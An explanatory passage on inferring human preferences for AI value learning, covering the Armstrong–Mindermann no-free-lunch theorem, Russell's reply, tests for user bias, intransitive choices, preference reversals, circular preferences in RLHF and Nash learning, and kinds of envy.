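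Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of an old problem in moral philosophy. David Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. In their version, the person's behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

### Why watching in more places does not help

Researchers already knew that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but the familiar kinds of ambiguity are milder. Some are harmless, such as being unable to tell whether every reward has been doubled or had the same constant added.

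Other ambiguity shrinks as the learner observes the person in more environments. If somebody walks to work through a park and past a bakery, they may like the park or the bakery. If the park closes for a week, their new route will help show which. A learner that could watch a rational person in every possible arrangement of the world would have only the harmless ambiguity left.

This remedy relies on the person being rational. When the park closes, someone who hates the bakery but perversely acts against that preference finds another way past it, just as someone who loves the bakery would. Each new environment adds another choice that fits both explanations.

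### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The perverse cake-hater looks like the sort of contrived hypothesis that this principle should rule out. Reviewers disagreed about much of the draft that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to a 2018 conference. One thought the no-free-lunch theorem added little to the 2017 result but considered the part about simplicity new and important.

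Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Some program outputs the simplest pair of planner and reward function compatible with a person's policy. A few more lines of code can run that planner on that reward function, which gives the policy. A few more can make a new planner that follows this policy whatever the rewards, and set every reward to zero. The new pair is the creature of habit, and its program is only those few lines longer than the program for the simplest compatible pair.

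The cake-lover takes just as little code to describe. Once the program has the policy, it can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The planner then picks the action with the highest reward, which takes little more than a loop.

The same reasoning applies to the right pair, the one that describes the person's values and mistakes as a sensible judge would. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every reward it receives and then proceeds exactly like p. Then

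(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

because the two minus signs cancel. A description of the person with exactly the opposite values is therefore longer than the right one by about two minus signs. A general preference for short descriptions gives the learner almost no reason to choose between them.

These lengths depend on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the right pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to languages that can express the few operations above briefly, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also extend the argument to measures of simplicity that count a program's running time. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of an earlier piece by Armstrong, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it suggests, but doesn't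 prove, that regularisation, which penalises needlessly complicated models in machine learning, would also fail.

Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why Occam's razor can work in physics despite this weakness. It describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. Both theories give the same predictions, so no experiment could favour one over the other, and believing in the angels makes no practical difference. The cake-lover and the cake-hater also give the same predictions, but a machine that maximises the cake-lover's rewards will bake, while one that maximises the cake-hater's will not.

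### The argument premise by premise

The whole argument comes to this:

1. Observing a person can at most reveal their policy.
2. With a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with that policy.
3. Simplicity does not pick out the right pair.
4. Serving the wrong reward function can cost the person a great deal.

A learner therefore needs some further assumptions before it can safely serve anyone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and a learner cannot get them from observation alone. Every learner that has succeeded in telling biases from values relied on such assumptions, including those Shah and colleagues built.

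The premise about observation assumes that the learner knows what a person would do in every situation, which no real learner ever will. But this knowledge, the person's policy, leaves out how they come to do what they do, so an opponent can hope that brain science will supply the missing information.

Nobody disputes the mathematics of the second premise, but the theorem's definition of a planner may be too broad. It counts any function from reward functions to policies as a planner, including one that ignores the rewards and one that systematically works against them. An opponent may object that no human works like that, which is probably true but is already an assumption about planners.

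The premise about simplicity combines two claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven. One claim, that the reversed pair is about as simple as the right one, needs hardly any support, because picking the smallest number takes no more code than picking the largest. A small difference in length could still be decisive. Under the usual way of turning lengths into probabilities, each extra bit halves the probability, so ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely. But those bits would come from the programming language and have nothing to do with the person. In a language built around minimizing, the reversed pair could even be shorter.

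The other claim, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the right pair is much more complicated than the creature of habit and the rest. They give three reasons. First, the right pair has to record how far each of the person's decisions is a mistake, while the creature of habit has no mistakes to record. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they were willing to pay for goods, and the right pair would have to specify why this influence was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people's judgments of rationality vary with culture, personality and even the order of the questions, so any set of judgments contains information that the policy does not. Third, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

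None of this is conclusive. If people's behaviour does come from something like wanting and planning, the right pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce the policy, so a search for the simplest explanation might find it before any of the wrong pairs. One reviewer at first called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, then found the explanation in the reply convincing. Another complained that the draft made strong claims about people without any experiment on people. But the conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because the reversed pair remains a candidate.

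The premise about how badly a learner could do describes a worst case. It covers every possible reward function, including ones that no human has ever had, so it does not show that a learner with ordinary assumptions would do badly for most people.

### Kasparov and the lump of coal

Russell agrees that people are not perfectly rational, but he denies that this makes it fundamentally impossible to learn about their preferences from their behaviour. He gave this reply in the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), a podcast episode about his book of that name.

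Russell starts with the kind of explanation he wants to reject. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion of the 1990s, seemed to want to win. He smiled and shook his fists when he won, and he was angry with himself when he lost. It is logically possible that he wanted to lose every game, but that his decision-making was so completely reversed that he kept finding the best move. Each victory would have made him miserable, and he would have jumped up and down when he tried to look miserable. Russell connects this with what the philosopher Donald Davidson called radical interpretation, and describes it as flipping every part of an explanation so that the result still fits the behavior.

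Russell objects that such an explanation makes the word "preference" meaningless. Nobody could sensibly maintain that a chess player wants to win if he always works his way into a position where he can give checkmate in one obvious move, and then resigns. Russell thinks an observer can work back from easy cases like this one to harder ones.

Choices outside chess can be just as easy. Someone offered a lump of coal or a $1,000 bill will take the bill. Russell calls it "daft" to insist that they prefer the coal but are too stupid to choose it. He concludes that a learner does need to assume what he calls minimal rationality, which means that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one.

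In the cake example, this amounts to setting q close to 1 whenever the choice is easy. That rules out the cake-hater and the Kasparov who wants to lose, but not the other two people in the table. The creature of habit has no preferences, and the rational cake-lover's reward function gives 1 to whatever they do, so neither ever misses an obvious chance to satisfy a preference. Similarly, a description of the Go champion Lee Sedol as wanting to play each of his losing moves would pass every test of minimal rationality.

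Russell must also assume that people want much the same thing in hard positions as in easy ones to exclude that description. He seems to do so when he works back from the checkmate in one. This is reasonable for a chess player, but it is a second assumption, and behaviour does not establish it either.

Much also depends on what counts as "obvious". Choosing between a doughnut and an apple requires no calculation, yet the person who regrets every doughnut still takes one most of the time. So an obvious choice must presumably be free of strong temptation as well as easy to work out, and somebody has to judge which choices qualify.

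### How much Russell and Armstrong still disagree

Armstrong answers objections of this kind, though not Russell by name, in *Is my result wrong?* He admits that the result seemed counter-intuitive to him at first. People do estimate each other's wants from behaviour, and the people they observe often confirm the estimates. He argues that this is because evolution gave people roughly the same "empathy module", a built-in way of inferring preferences from behaviour. When two observers and the person they are observing all agree about what that person wants, all three have applied the same assumptions without noticing.

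On this account both sides are correct. People infer preferences from behaviour every day, but they can do so only with the assumptions. Armstrong says that in a typical exchange he argues that B does not follow without A, and the other person replies that A is obviously true, so B is true. Since he also plans to assume A, he sees only a difference of emphasis. He chooses to accept A because it agrees with people's intuitions, while his opponents hold that A is true.

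Asked about the paper on the podcast, Russell also called the disagreement a matter of emphasis and said, "I don't think we radically disagree." He isn't worried about the possibility of radical interpretation, because people infer each other's preferences reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few minimal assumptions will let a learner infer the rest from enough data. Armstrong's programme for combining a person's preferences, the subject of the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), likewise has designers build in the right assumptions.

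The remaining disagreement is therefore less about logic than about how far people's shared assumptions reach. Armstrong expects them to fail in untypical situations, such as when people have altered their own minds, and he thinks a powerful AI could transform the world into something untypical. In his example, programmers training a clickbait detector must first collect articles that people will click on but would not really want to read. The programmers feel as if they are gathering data, but they are relying on their own empathy to decide what readers want. That works well enough as long as the readers resemble the programmers and new articles resemble the ones they collected.

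A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two harder cases. Someone drinks coffee every day, and a machine infers that they would rather drink less but cannot wake up without it. Someone else has never tried heroin, but if they did, they would be happy and act as if they wanted more. A machine might therefore infer that they want heroin and that abstaining is a mistake. Both inferences treat one pattern of behaviour as the error and another as the preference, without assuming that anyone is perverse.

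Nearly everybody would accept the first inference and reject the second, but minimal rationality doesn't explain why, since neither choice is obvious in the way the $1,000 bill is. Russell's reply is convincing against the claim that Kasparov might have wanted to lose, but it helps much less with the coffee case. A machine that assists people will encounter many more cases like the coffee than like Kasparov.

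### Speech, regret, shared judgments and the brain

A learner could ask the coffee drinker, but it would have to assume that people mostly mean what they say. Speech is also behaviour, so it belongs to the policy, and a cake-hater who perversely acts against their own preferences would say they love cake. Even sincere people often do not speak literally. Russell notes on the Future of Life Institute podcast that "Can you pass the salt?" is not a question about physical ability. The listener has to infer what the speaker is trying to achieve, so asking people does not remove the need for that kind of inference. But if the learner assumes rough sincerity, a remark such as "I wish I drank less coffee" gives it evidence about which part of the behaviour is the mistake, and counting cups could not provide that evidence.

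Regret seems to identify mistakes even more directly, as with the person who gives in to the doughnut and is sorry every time. But a learner that relies on regret assumes that people judge better looking back than they did when choosing, which isn't always true. Someone who makes a good bet and loses may regret it, although they would be right to make the same bet again. The learner could give more weight to regrets that persist after calm reflection, but then it would need a way to decide what counts as calm.

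People's judgments of each other are perhaps the most promising source of evidence about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people routinely call each other irrational and often agree about it. Since the no-free-lunch theorem applies to human observers too, these people must share normative assumptions, which a designer could try to identify. But in a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. *Is my result wrong?* reports that Americans tended to point to the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued with them. People also partly overlook their own biases. A designer who collects such judgments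 would get a usable answer about the chess blunder, but would have to choose whom to believe about the puzzle.

In the piece that contains the line "Humans have no values… nor do any agent", Armstrong argues that a learner still couldn't tell a mistake from an unusual preference even if it knew how a person's brain was wired. His example is a very simple agent, H, that presses one of two buttons, B(0) or B(1). It starts with B(0) and switches to the other button whenever an outsider presses a third button, X. It shuts off after a fixed number of turns. This describes H completely, so a neuroscientist would find nothing more inside it.

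H's wiring is still consistent with three accounts of what it values. H might want to press B(0), in which case X is something like coercive brain surgery. H might want to press B(1), in which case X releases it from tiresome social obligations. Or X might change which button gives H pleasure, in which case H is perfectly rational throughout.

One can object that H is too simple to have values, and that a brain contains much more for a theory of values to fit. Knowing the mechanism could certainly narrow the possibilities. Two people who always take the cake might do so through different processes, only one of which involves imagining the taste, and a brain scan could reveal the difference even though they behave the same way. But someone would still have to decide that imagining the taste is part of wanting the cake and that reaching for it automatically is not. Brain research could support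 that decision by showing that it fits neatly with how the brain is organised, but could not settle the question on its own.

### Finding a bias by intervening

A system could test the person instead of waiting for such evidence. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked when an AI system can tell a user with a hidden bias from one without, first by watching users and then by changing what happens to them.

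The user repeatedly chooses among several options, such as bakeries, each of which turns out well or badly with a fixed but unknown probability. The user updates their beliefs correctly on what they perceive, and tends to choose the bakery they believe is best while sometimes trying others. A biased user misperceives some outcomes. The system sees which bakery the user visits but not how the visit went.

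The simplest bias in the model is static, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the user expects. The user perceives a good visit as good with probability u and a bad visit as good with probability v. If μ is the true share of good visits, the share that seems good to them is

ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

Suppose a user notices only half of all good visits and never mistakes a bad visit for a good one, so that u is 0.5 and v is 0. One bakery is good 80% of the time and another 60%, but to this user the bakeries seem good 40% and 30% of the time. An unbiased user who started with the same beliefs, in a town where the bakeries really were good 40% and 30% of the time, would make every sequence of choices with the same probability. So no method that uses only choices can tell the two users apart better than chance, however many choices it has. The researchers confirmed this in simulations, where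 their classifiers were right 50% of the time. An observer who also saw whether each visit was good could tell the users apart.

The researchers then studied confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. Their user tends to perceive a bad visit as good when expecting a good one, and this tendency grows with the user's confidence. As a result, the user can get stuck with an inferior bakery permanently. After 1,000 rounds of one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones, with losses measured against always choosing the best option.

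The trap can also be used to identify biased users. The system picks an option that the user is confident about and makes it fail repeatedly. An unbiased user learns from the failures and abandons the option, while a biased user explains them away and keeps choosing it. When the system could also dictate the user's choices during the test, 16 rounds were enough to make the two kinds of user behave almost entirely differently afterwards (a total variation distance of 0.9, where 1 means no overlap). When it could only spoil options that the user had chosen freely, it needed 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, an average of 9.6 instead of 16.1. The researchers' formula guaranteed success in that second setting only after 260 rounds.

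The same test can fail to reveal a static bias. A user who notices half of all good visits and an unbiased user both perceive a spoiled visit as bad, so their choices still match. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would reveal a static bias when v is above zero, and whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose learner knew the whole policy, including what the person would do if somebody spoiled their visits. Intervening works here because the model contains only two kinds of user, both of whom want good outcomes and reason correctly from what they perceive. Someone who goes to the same bakery out of habit, or out of loyalty to the baker, would also sit through 16 bad visits, and the test would classify them as biased. The researchers who built the model mention that it leaves out habits, attitudes to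 risk and changing goals, among other things.

They tested the method only on simulated users, and they consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real ones. They also want a strict ban on fabricating outcomes, and would limit tests on people to low-stakes settings, with consent and genuine evidence against the belief being tested. Fake evidence would make the test less accurate as well as dishonest. If the bakery was good and the system faked the failures, the biased user who keeps trusting it is closer to the truth than the unbiased user who leaves.

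## Preferences that contradict each other

The methods described so far look for one set of values behind a person's mistakes. But some people may have no such set, because their preferences contradict each other.

A person's preferences are inconsistent if no single ranking of the options matches all of them. Occasional slips don't make them inconsistent. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) defines preferring x to y as choosing x over y more than half the time, so someone who takes the doughnut on most days and the apple on the others still prefers doughnuts.

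Preferences can be inconsistent in several ways. If they are intransitive, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In a preference reversal, a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. In a framing effect, the preference depends on how the options are described. Preferences can also conflict over time, as when a dieter plans in the morning to eat an apple at lunch but wants a doughnut when lunch comes.

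The best-known framing effect comes from a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and would otherwise save nobody. The certain programme appealed to 72% of people. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that under the first one 400 people would die, and only 22% chose it. A reward function over outcomes can't account for the change, because 200 survivors out of 600 and 400 deaths out of 600 are the same outcome. (Each person saw only one version, so the experiment shows that wording shifts a group's choices but doesn't catch any individual in a contradiction.)

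### Why no reward function fits a circle

Suppose a reward function r gives the higher number to whichever option the person prefers.

1. Then r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A).
2. The first two give r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third.

Adding Boltzmann noise doesn't remove the contradiction. For any β above zero, the formula gives the option with the higher reward a probability of more than 50%, so no reward function can fit a person whose preferences form a cycle, even if they make each choice in the cycle only most of the time.

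A designer could remove the contradiction by treating "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes with different rewards. But a reward function that distinguishes outcomes this finely can fit any set of choices, so the learner can't use it to predict choices between pairs it hasn't seen.

### The money pump

Someone with circular preferences looks easy to exploit. Suppose they hold A and will pay a cent to swap what they have for something they prefer. A trader offers them C for A, then B for C, then A for B. They accept each trade and end up with A again, three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump, and many take it to show that circular preferences are irrational.

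The main reply is that people can look ahead. If the person knows that all three offers are coming, they can reason backwards from the last one. Once they hold B, they will swap it for A, so trading C for B means ending up with A, which they like less than C. They therefore refuse the second swap and keep C, having paid one cent for something they prefer to A.

Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps that also exploit people who look ahead, for instance by having the trader return with new offers after a refusal. Even these need a trader who knows the person's preferences and controls what is on offer. The argument shows that circular preferences can lose people money when they deal with such a trader, but not that these preferences are always a mistake.

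### Tversky's gambles

Tversky thought that sensible people could form circular preferences by following a sensible rule. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that the tests are imprecise, so they ignore differences of three points or less and choose the more experienced applicant in those cases. Xavier scores 120 and has six years of experience, Yvonne scores 123 and has four, and Zoe scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers Xavier to Yvonne and Yvonne to Zoe because of their experience, but prefers Zoe to Xavier because a six-point difference is too large to ignore.

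To see whether people choose like this, he designed five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed each chance as a slice of a disc, without numbers, so similar chances were hard to tell apart. He expected people to choose by the prize when the chances were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.

Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose first choices fitted this pattern. They returned once a week for five weeks and faced each pair 20 times. Six of the eight had circular preferences, always in the direction he predicted, and for five of them he could statistically reject the hypothesis that their preferences were consistent. One student took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70% of the time and the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60% of the time, but took the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00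 one 85% of the time.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants, and Tversky again retested those who seemed to follow the rule, 15 in all. Their choices were circular in about 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% that noisy but consistent preferences would have predicted. When one student saw his circular choices, he said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But after hearing the rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

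Tversky also proved that the problem goes well beyond this one rule. If people compare options with at least three attributes by adding up the advantages on each attribute, circular preferences are impossible only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) also starts from differences that do not count in proportion, and concludes that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. If that is right, a learner that removes every circle will sometimes remove something the person has good reason to want.

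Tversky chose the gambles and the students to produce circles, so his figures don't show how common circles are. Other researchers doubt that he found any. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) traces the controversy to his statistics, which did not allow each participant to have a different true ranking.

A person's ranking may also change from one day to the next. Any ranking of three options can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a circle. So if somebody always has a consistent ranking, even one that keeps changing, the percentages of the time they choose in line with each of the three preferences can add up to at most 200%. The person who chooses each of the doughnut, the apple and the yoghurt over the next one in the circle 70% of the time has a total of 210%, so changing between consistent rankings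 can't explain their choices. Tversky's student has a total of 215%. But each of his percentages comes from only 20 choices, and the standard error of the total is about 17 points, so he may well have had a consistent ranking every time he chose.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity. Counting choices may not settle the matter, so Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), also use the time people take to choose. People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference.

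### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

The evidence for preference reversals is much stronger. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired safe bets with long shots of about the same average value. One safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot paired with it had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose a bet from each pair, then put a price on each bet separately.

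| Participants | How they priced the bets | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Highest buying price, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Lowest selling price, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the times people chose the bet in question. In the first experiment, 73% of the students reversed every time they chose the safe bet.

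Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether a single ranking with random slips could explain these results. No rate of slips fitted, and the closest fit would have made the two kinds of reversal equally common. They concluded that people choose and price in different ways. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. They have no such starting point when they choose. In the second experiment, bigger prizes on the long shots raised their prices but had no effect on choices, while bigger possible losses affected choices but not prices.

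After the third experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 participants and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six gave way after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they heard how a money pump could exploit them. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. The researchers did not call the behaviour irrational, arguing that a rough method of pricing saves effort and that the world outside the laboratory is not usually designed to take advantage of it.

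The economists Grether and Plott (1979) designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to show that the psychologists' findings did not apply to economics. But the reversals persisted despite their changes of method, as Collins and James (2015) recount. Reversals even seemed more common when participants played for money, although later researchers have questioned the measure used for that comparison. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino and also found reversals.

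A preference reversal looks circular: the person prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to a sum of money, and the money to the safe bet. But Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found that intransitivity could not adequately explain the effect. The main cause was how people were asked, and above all that they tended to price long shots too high. A system learning someone's preferences would therefore need to correct the inflated price, and the underlying ranking may be perfectly consistent. The finding also suggests that raters could rank a chatbot's answers differently when they score them one at a time than when they choose between pairs.

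### The longer trial in cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, found a conflict between what people feel during an experience and what they want afterwards. They had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. The longer trial therefore included all the pain of the shorter one, plus 30 seconds of milder pain.

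When the 32 students were told they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 chose the longer one. These included 17 of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen noticeably during the extra half minute, and 5 of the other 11. In a second study without the device that recorded discomfort from moment to moment, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

The researchers explained this with a pattern they had already found in people's memories of films and medical examinations. People judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst and final moments, and give little weight to its length. On a scale from 0 to 14, discomfort after 60 seconds was about 8.4 in both trials, and in the longer one it then fell to about 5.7. If discomfort peaked at 60 seconds, the average is 8.4 for the shorter trial and about 7 for the longer one. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use this knowledge when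 they chose.

Kahneman later called the two sides of this conflict the experiencing self and the remembering self. IRL usually assumes that a person's total reward is the sum of their rewards at each moment, so a learner that saw the students choose the longer trial would conclude that they enjoyed the last 30 seconds. If it also measured their discomfort, it would find that they didn't enjoy them, and it would have to decide whether to satisfy the preferences of the experiencing self or the remembering self.

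Kahneman and colleagues considered the choice a mistake. They didn't think that students who had just spent 60 seconds in the water would have turned down a dry towel for the sake of a better memory. They were less sure whether a doctor should add some milder pain to the end of a painful procedure if this would leave the patient with a better memory of it. Few patients would agree to this beforehand, yet most of those who had tried both versions would probably choose the longer one again. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, denies that the results pose any serious ethical dilemma. The towel argument is persuasive for a minute of cold water, but a patient who will remember a procedure for years may reasonably care how they remember it.

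### What a circle does to RLHF

Suppose raters compare three chatbot answers, seeing each pair equally often. They choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. Each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so it wins half overall. The Bradley-Terry model fits best when the number of wins it predicts for each answer matches the actual number. It therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although the raters favoured one side of each pair by two to one.

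If raters compare some pairs more often than others, the model produces a ranking that depends on how often each pair was compared. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, but compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs. The best fit puts A first, C second and B last. It predicts that raters will choose A over C 57% of the time, when they actually choose C over A two times in three.

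*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains circles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons, as with Tversky's employer. But a group of raters can produce a circle even if each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) identifies it as a problem for any method that combines the preferences of many people.

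Comparisons pooled from different types of rater look the same as comparisons from a single rater whose ranking keeps changing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that developers cannot identify the types of rater in a mixed group from comparisons between two answers, and that they need rankings of three or more.

### Answering with a lottery

Some newer methods don't use scores. The best known is Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, developers train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer the first. They then set up a game in which two policies compete to give the answer that the preference model favours. The goal is to reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing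 its answers while the other stays the same.

In the circle above, a policy that always gives A loses two times in three to one that always gives C, and always giving B or C has the same weakness. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. This policy wins 50% of the time against any opponent.

The two approaches can favour different answers. Suppose raters choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model gives A the highest score because A wins the most overall. A chatbot that maximised the score would therefore always give A, although most raters prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy gives C two times in three and A and B one time in six each. No rival policy would beat it on average, but it gives B as often as A, even though nine raters in ten prefer A to B.

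*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that an equilibrium exists whatever the preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when no answer beats all the others, the equilibrium has to be a mixture of answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies how likely it is that no answer beats all the others.

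Much of the recent work tries to find the equilibrium. Most algorithms penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model, which makes the equilibrium unique but also changes which policy the algorithm reaches. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that one algorithm reaches the original equilibrium without the penalty, provided that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to diffusion models, which many image generators use. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces the game with a random process on a network of comparisons, which also preserves circular preferences.

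These methods represent contradictions accurately but do not explain them. A lottery may be a fair compromise among three raters who disagree, but one person who asks for medical advice three times and gets three different answers would probably not be satisfied. Suppose also that the raters chose C over A only because C flattered them. Without that mistake, A would beat both its rivals and should be the answer every time, yet the equilibrium gives the mistaken preference the same weight as the other two.

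### Three responses to the dieter

Behavioural welfare economists have argued for years about what is good for people whose choices contradict each other. The dieter is a good test of their proposals. Suppose the dieter plans every morning for 30 days to eat an apple at lunch, but eats a doughnut instead on 22 of those days.

One response is to assume that contradictions are mistakes and look for the true ranking behind them. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, does this for circular choices. His rule keeps a preference for A over B only if whatever the person prefers to A they also prefer to B, and whatever they like less than B they also like less than A. In a circle of three, no preference meets these conditions, so the rule leaves all three options unranked.

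What a learner concludes about the dieter depends on which choices it counts. The 30 plans and the eight apples make 38 choices for the apple out of 60, so a learner that pools them will conclude that the dieter prefers apples. If it had asked about the dieter's plans only four times, it would have counted 12 choices for the apple out of 34 and concluded that the dieter prefers doughnuts. The dieter is the same in both cases, so this kind of count can't be finding their true ranking. A designer who wants to use this response must first decide whether the plans or the lunches are the errors.

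Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, wanted to avoid that decision. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the time of day, the wording or the arrangement of the counter. This rule makes circular rankings impossible. Somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A still has to pick something when all three are on offer. If they pick A, they have chosen it when C was available, so C does not rank above A.

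The dieter chooses the apple in the morning and usually the doughnut at lunch, so neither ranks above the other. If they never choose a stale roll when either is available, both rank above the roll. A machine that follows this rule will rightly not serve the roll, but the rule doesn't help it decide between the apple and the doughnut, which is the only decision the dieter needs help with. Every new situation in which people choose differently also removes another comparison from the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard choices that come from a misunderstanding, such as a false belief that the doughnuts are sugar-free. But an analyst who discards the lunchtime choices because the dieter was tempted is siding with the dieter's morning plan.

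When a person's preferences conflict, a system that learns them can at least leave two options unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends partial orders and similar representations, which allow this, whereas a reward function must assign each option a number. The system could then ask the person which option they prefer, though the answer might depend on when it asks. A dieter, for example, might answer differently before breakfast than when ordering food.

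In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject the search for a true ranking. They argue that behavioural economists treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and try to recover what that agent wants, without psychological evidence that it exists. Suppose a person takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Someone with flawless reasoning, full attention and complete self-control might still feel more like eating whatever they saw first. This violates no principle of logic, so correcting the person's reasoning may not reveal which they "really" prefer.

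How well this applies to the dieter depends on what they think at lunch. If they believe the apple would be better even as they reach for the doughnut, they are failing by a standard they hold at that moment, and we can call it a mistake without positing an inner agent. But if they sincerely want the doughnut at noon and just as sincerely regret it at three, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden have the stronger argument, because neither judgment is obviously the true one.

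Sugden proposes giving people the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, which for the dieter means offering both the apple and the doughnut. A machine that did this would not have to decide which of the dieter's conflicting preferences to serve. But it would still have to put one of the two at the front when laying out lunch, and that placement may influence what the dieter picks.

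## Envy, pride and spite

Someone can reason well, have consistent preferences and still want other people to be worse off. For example, a person might take the last doughnut because a colleague was looking forward to it.

### What envy is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* describes envy as distress at lacking some good that a rival has. Suppose Bob builds a swimming pool and his neighbour Ann can't afford one. If she merely longs for a pool, a picture of one in a magazine would upset her as much as Bob's does. If she envies Bob, it bothers her that he has a pool and she doesn't. Attitudes other than envy could also turn her against Bob or his pool.

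| Attitude | How Ann might have it |
|---|---|
| Envy | It pains her that Bob has a pool and she does not |
| Jealousy | She fears that her best friend now prefers Bob's company to hers |
| Resentment | She believes that Bob cheated to get the money for the pool |
| Dislike of inequality | She objects to some neighbours having pools and others not, even when she has one |
| Pride in rank | She owned the only pool in the street and enjoys it less now that Bob has one |
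| Spite | She would pay to have Bob's pool drained, though she gains nothing else by it |
| Sadism | She enjoys Bob's suffering, whatever he owns |

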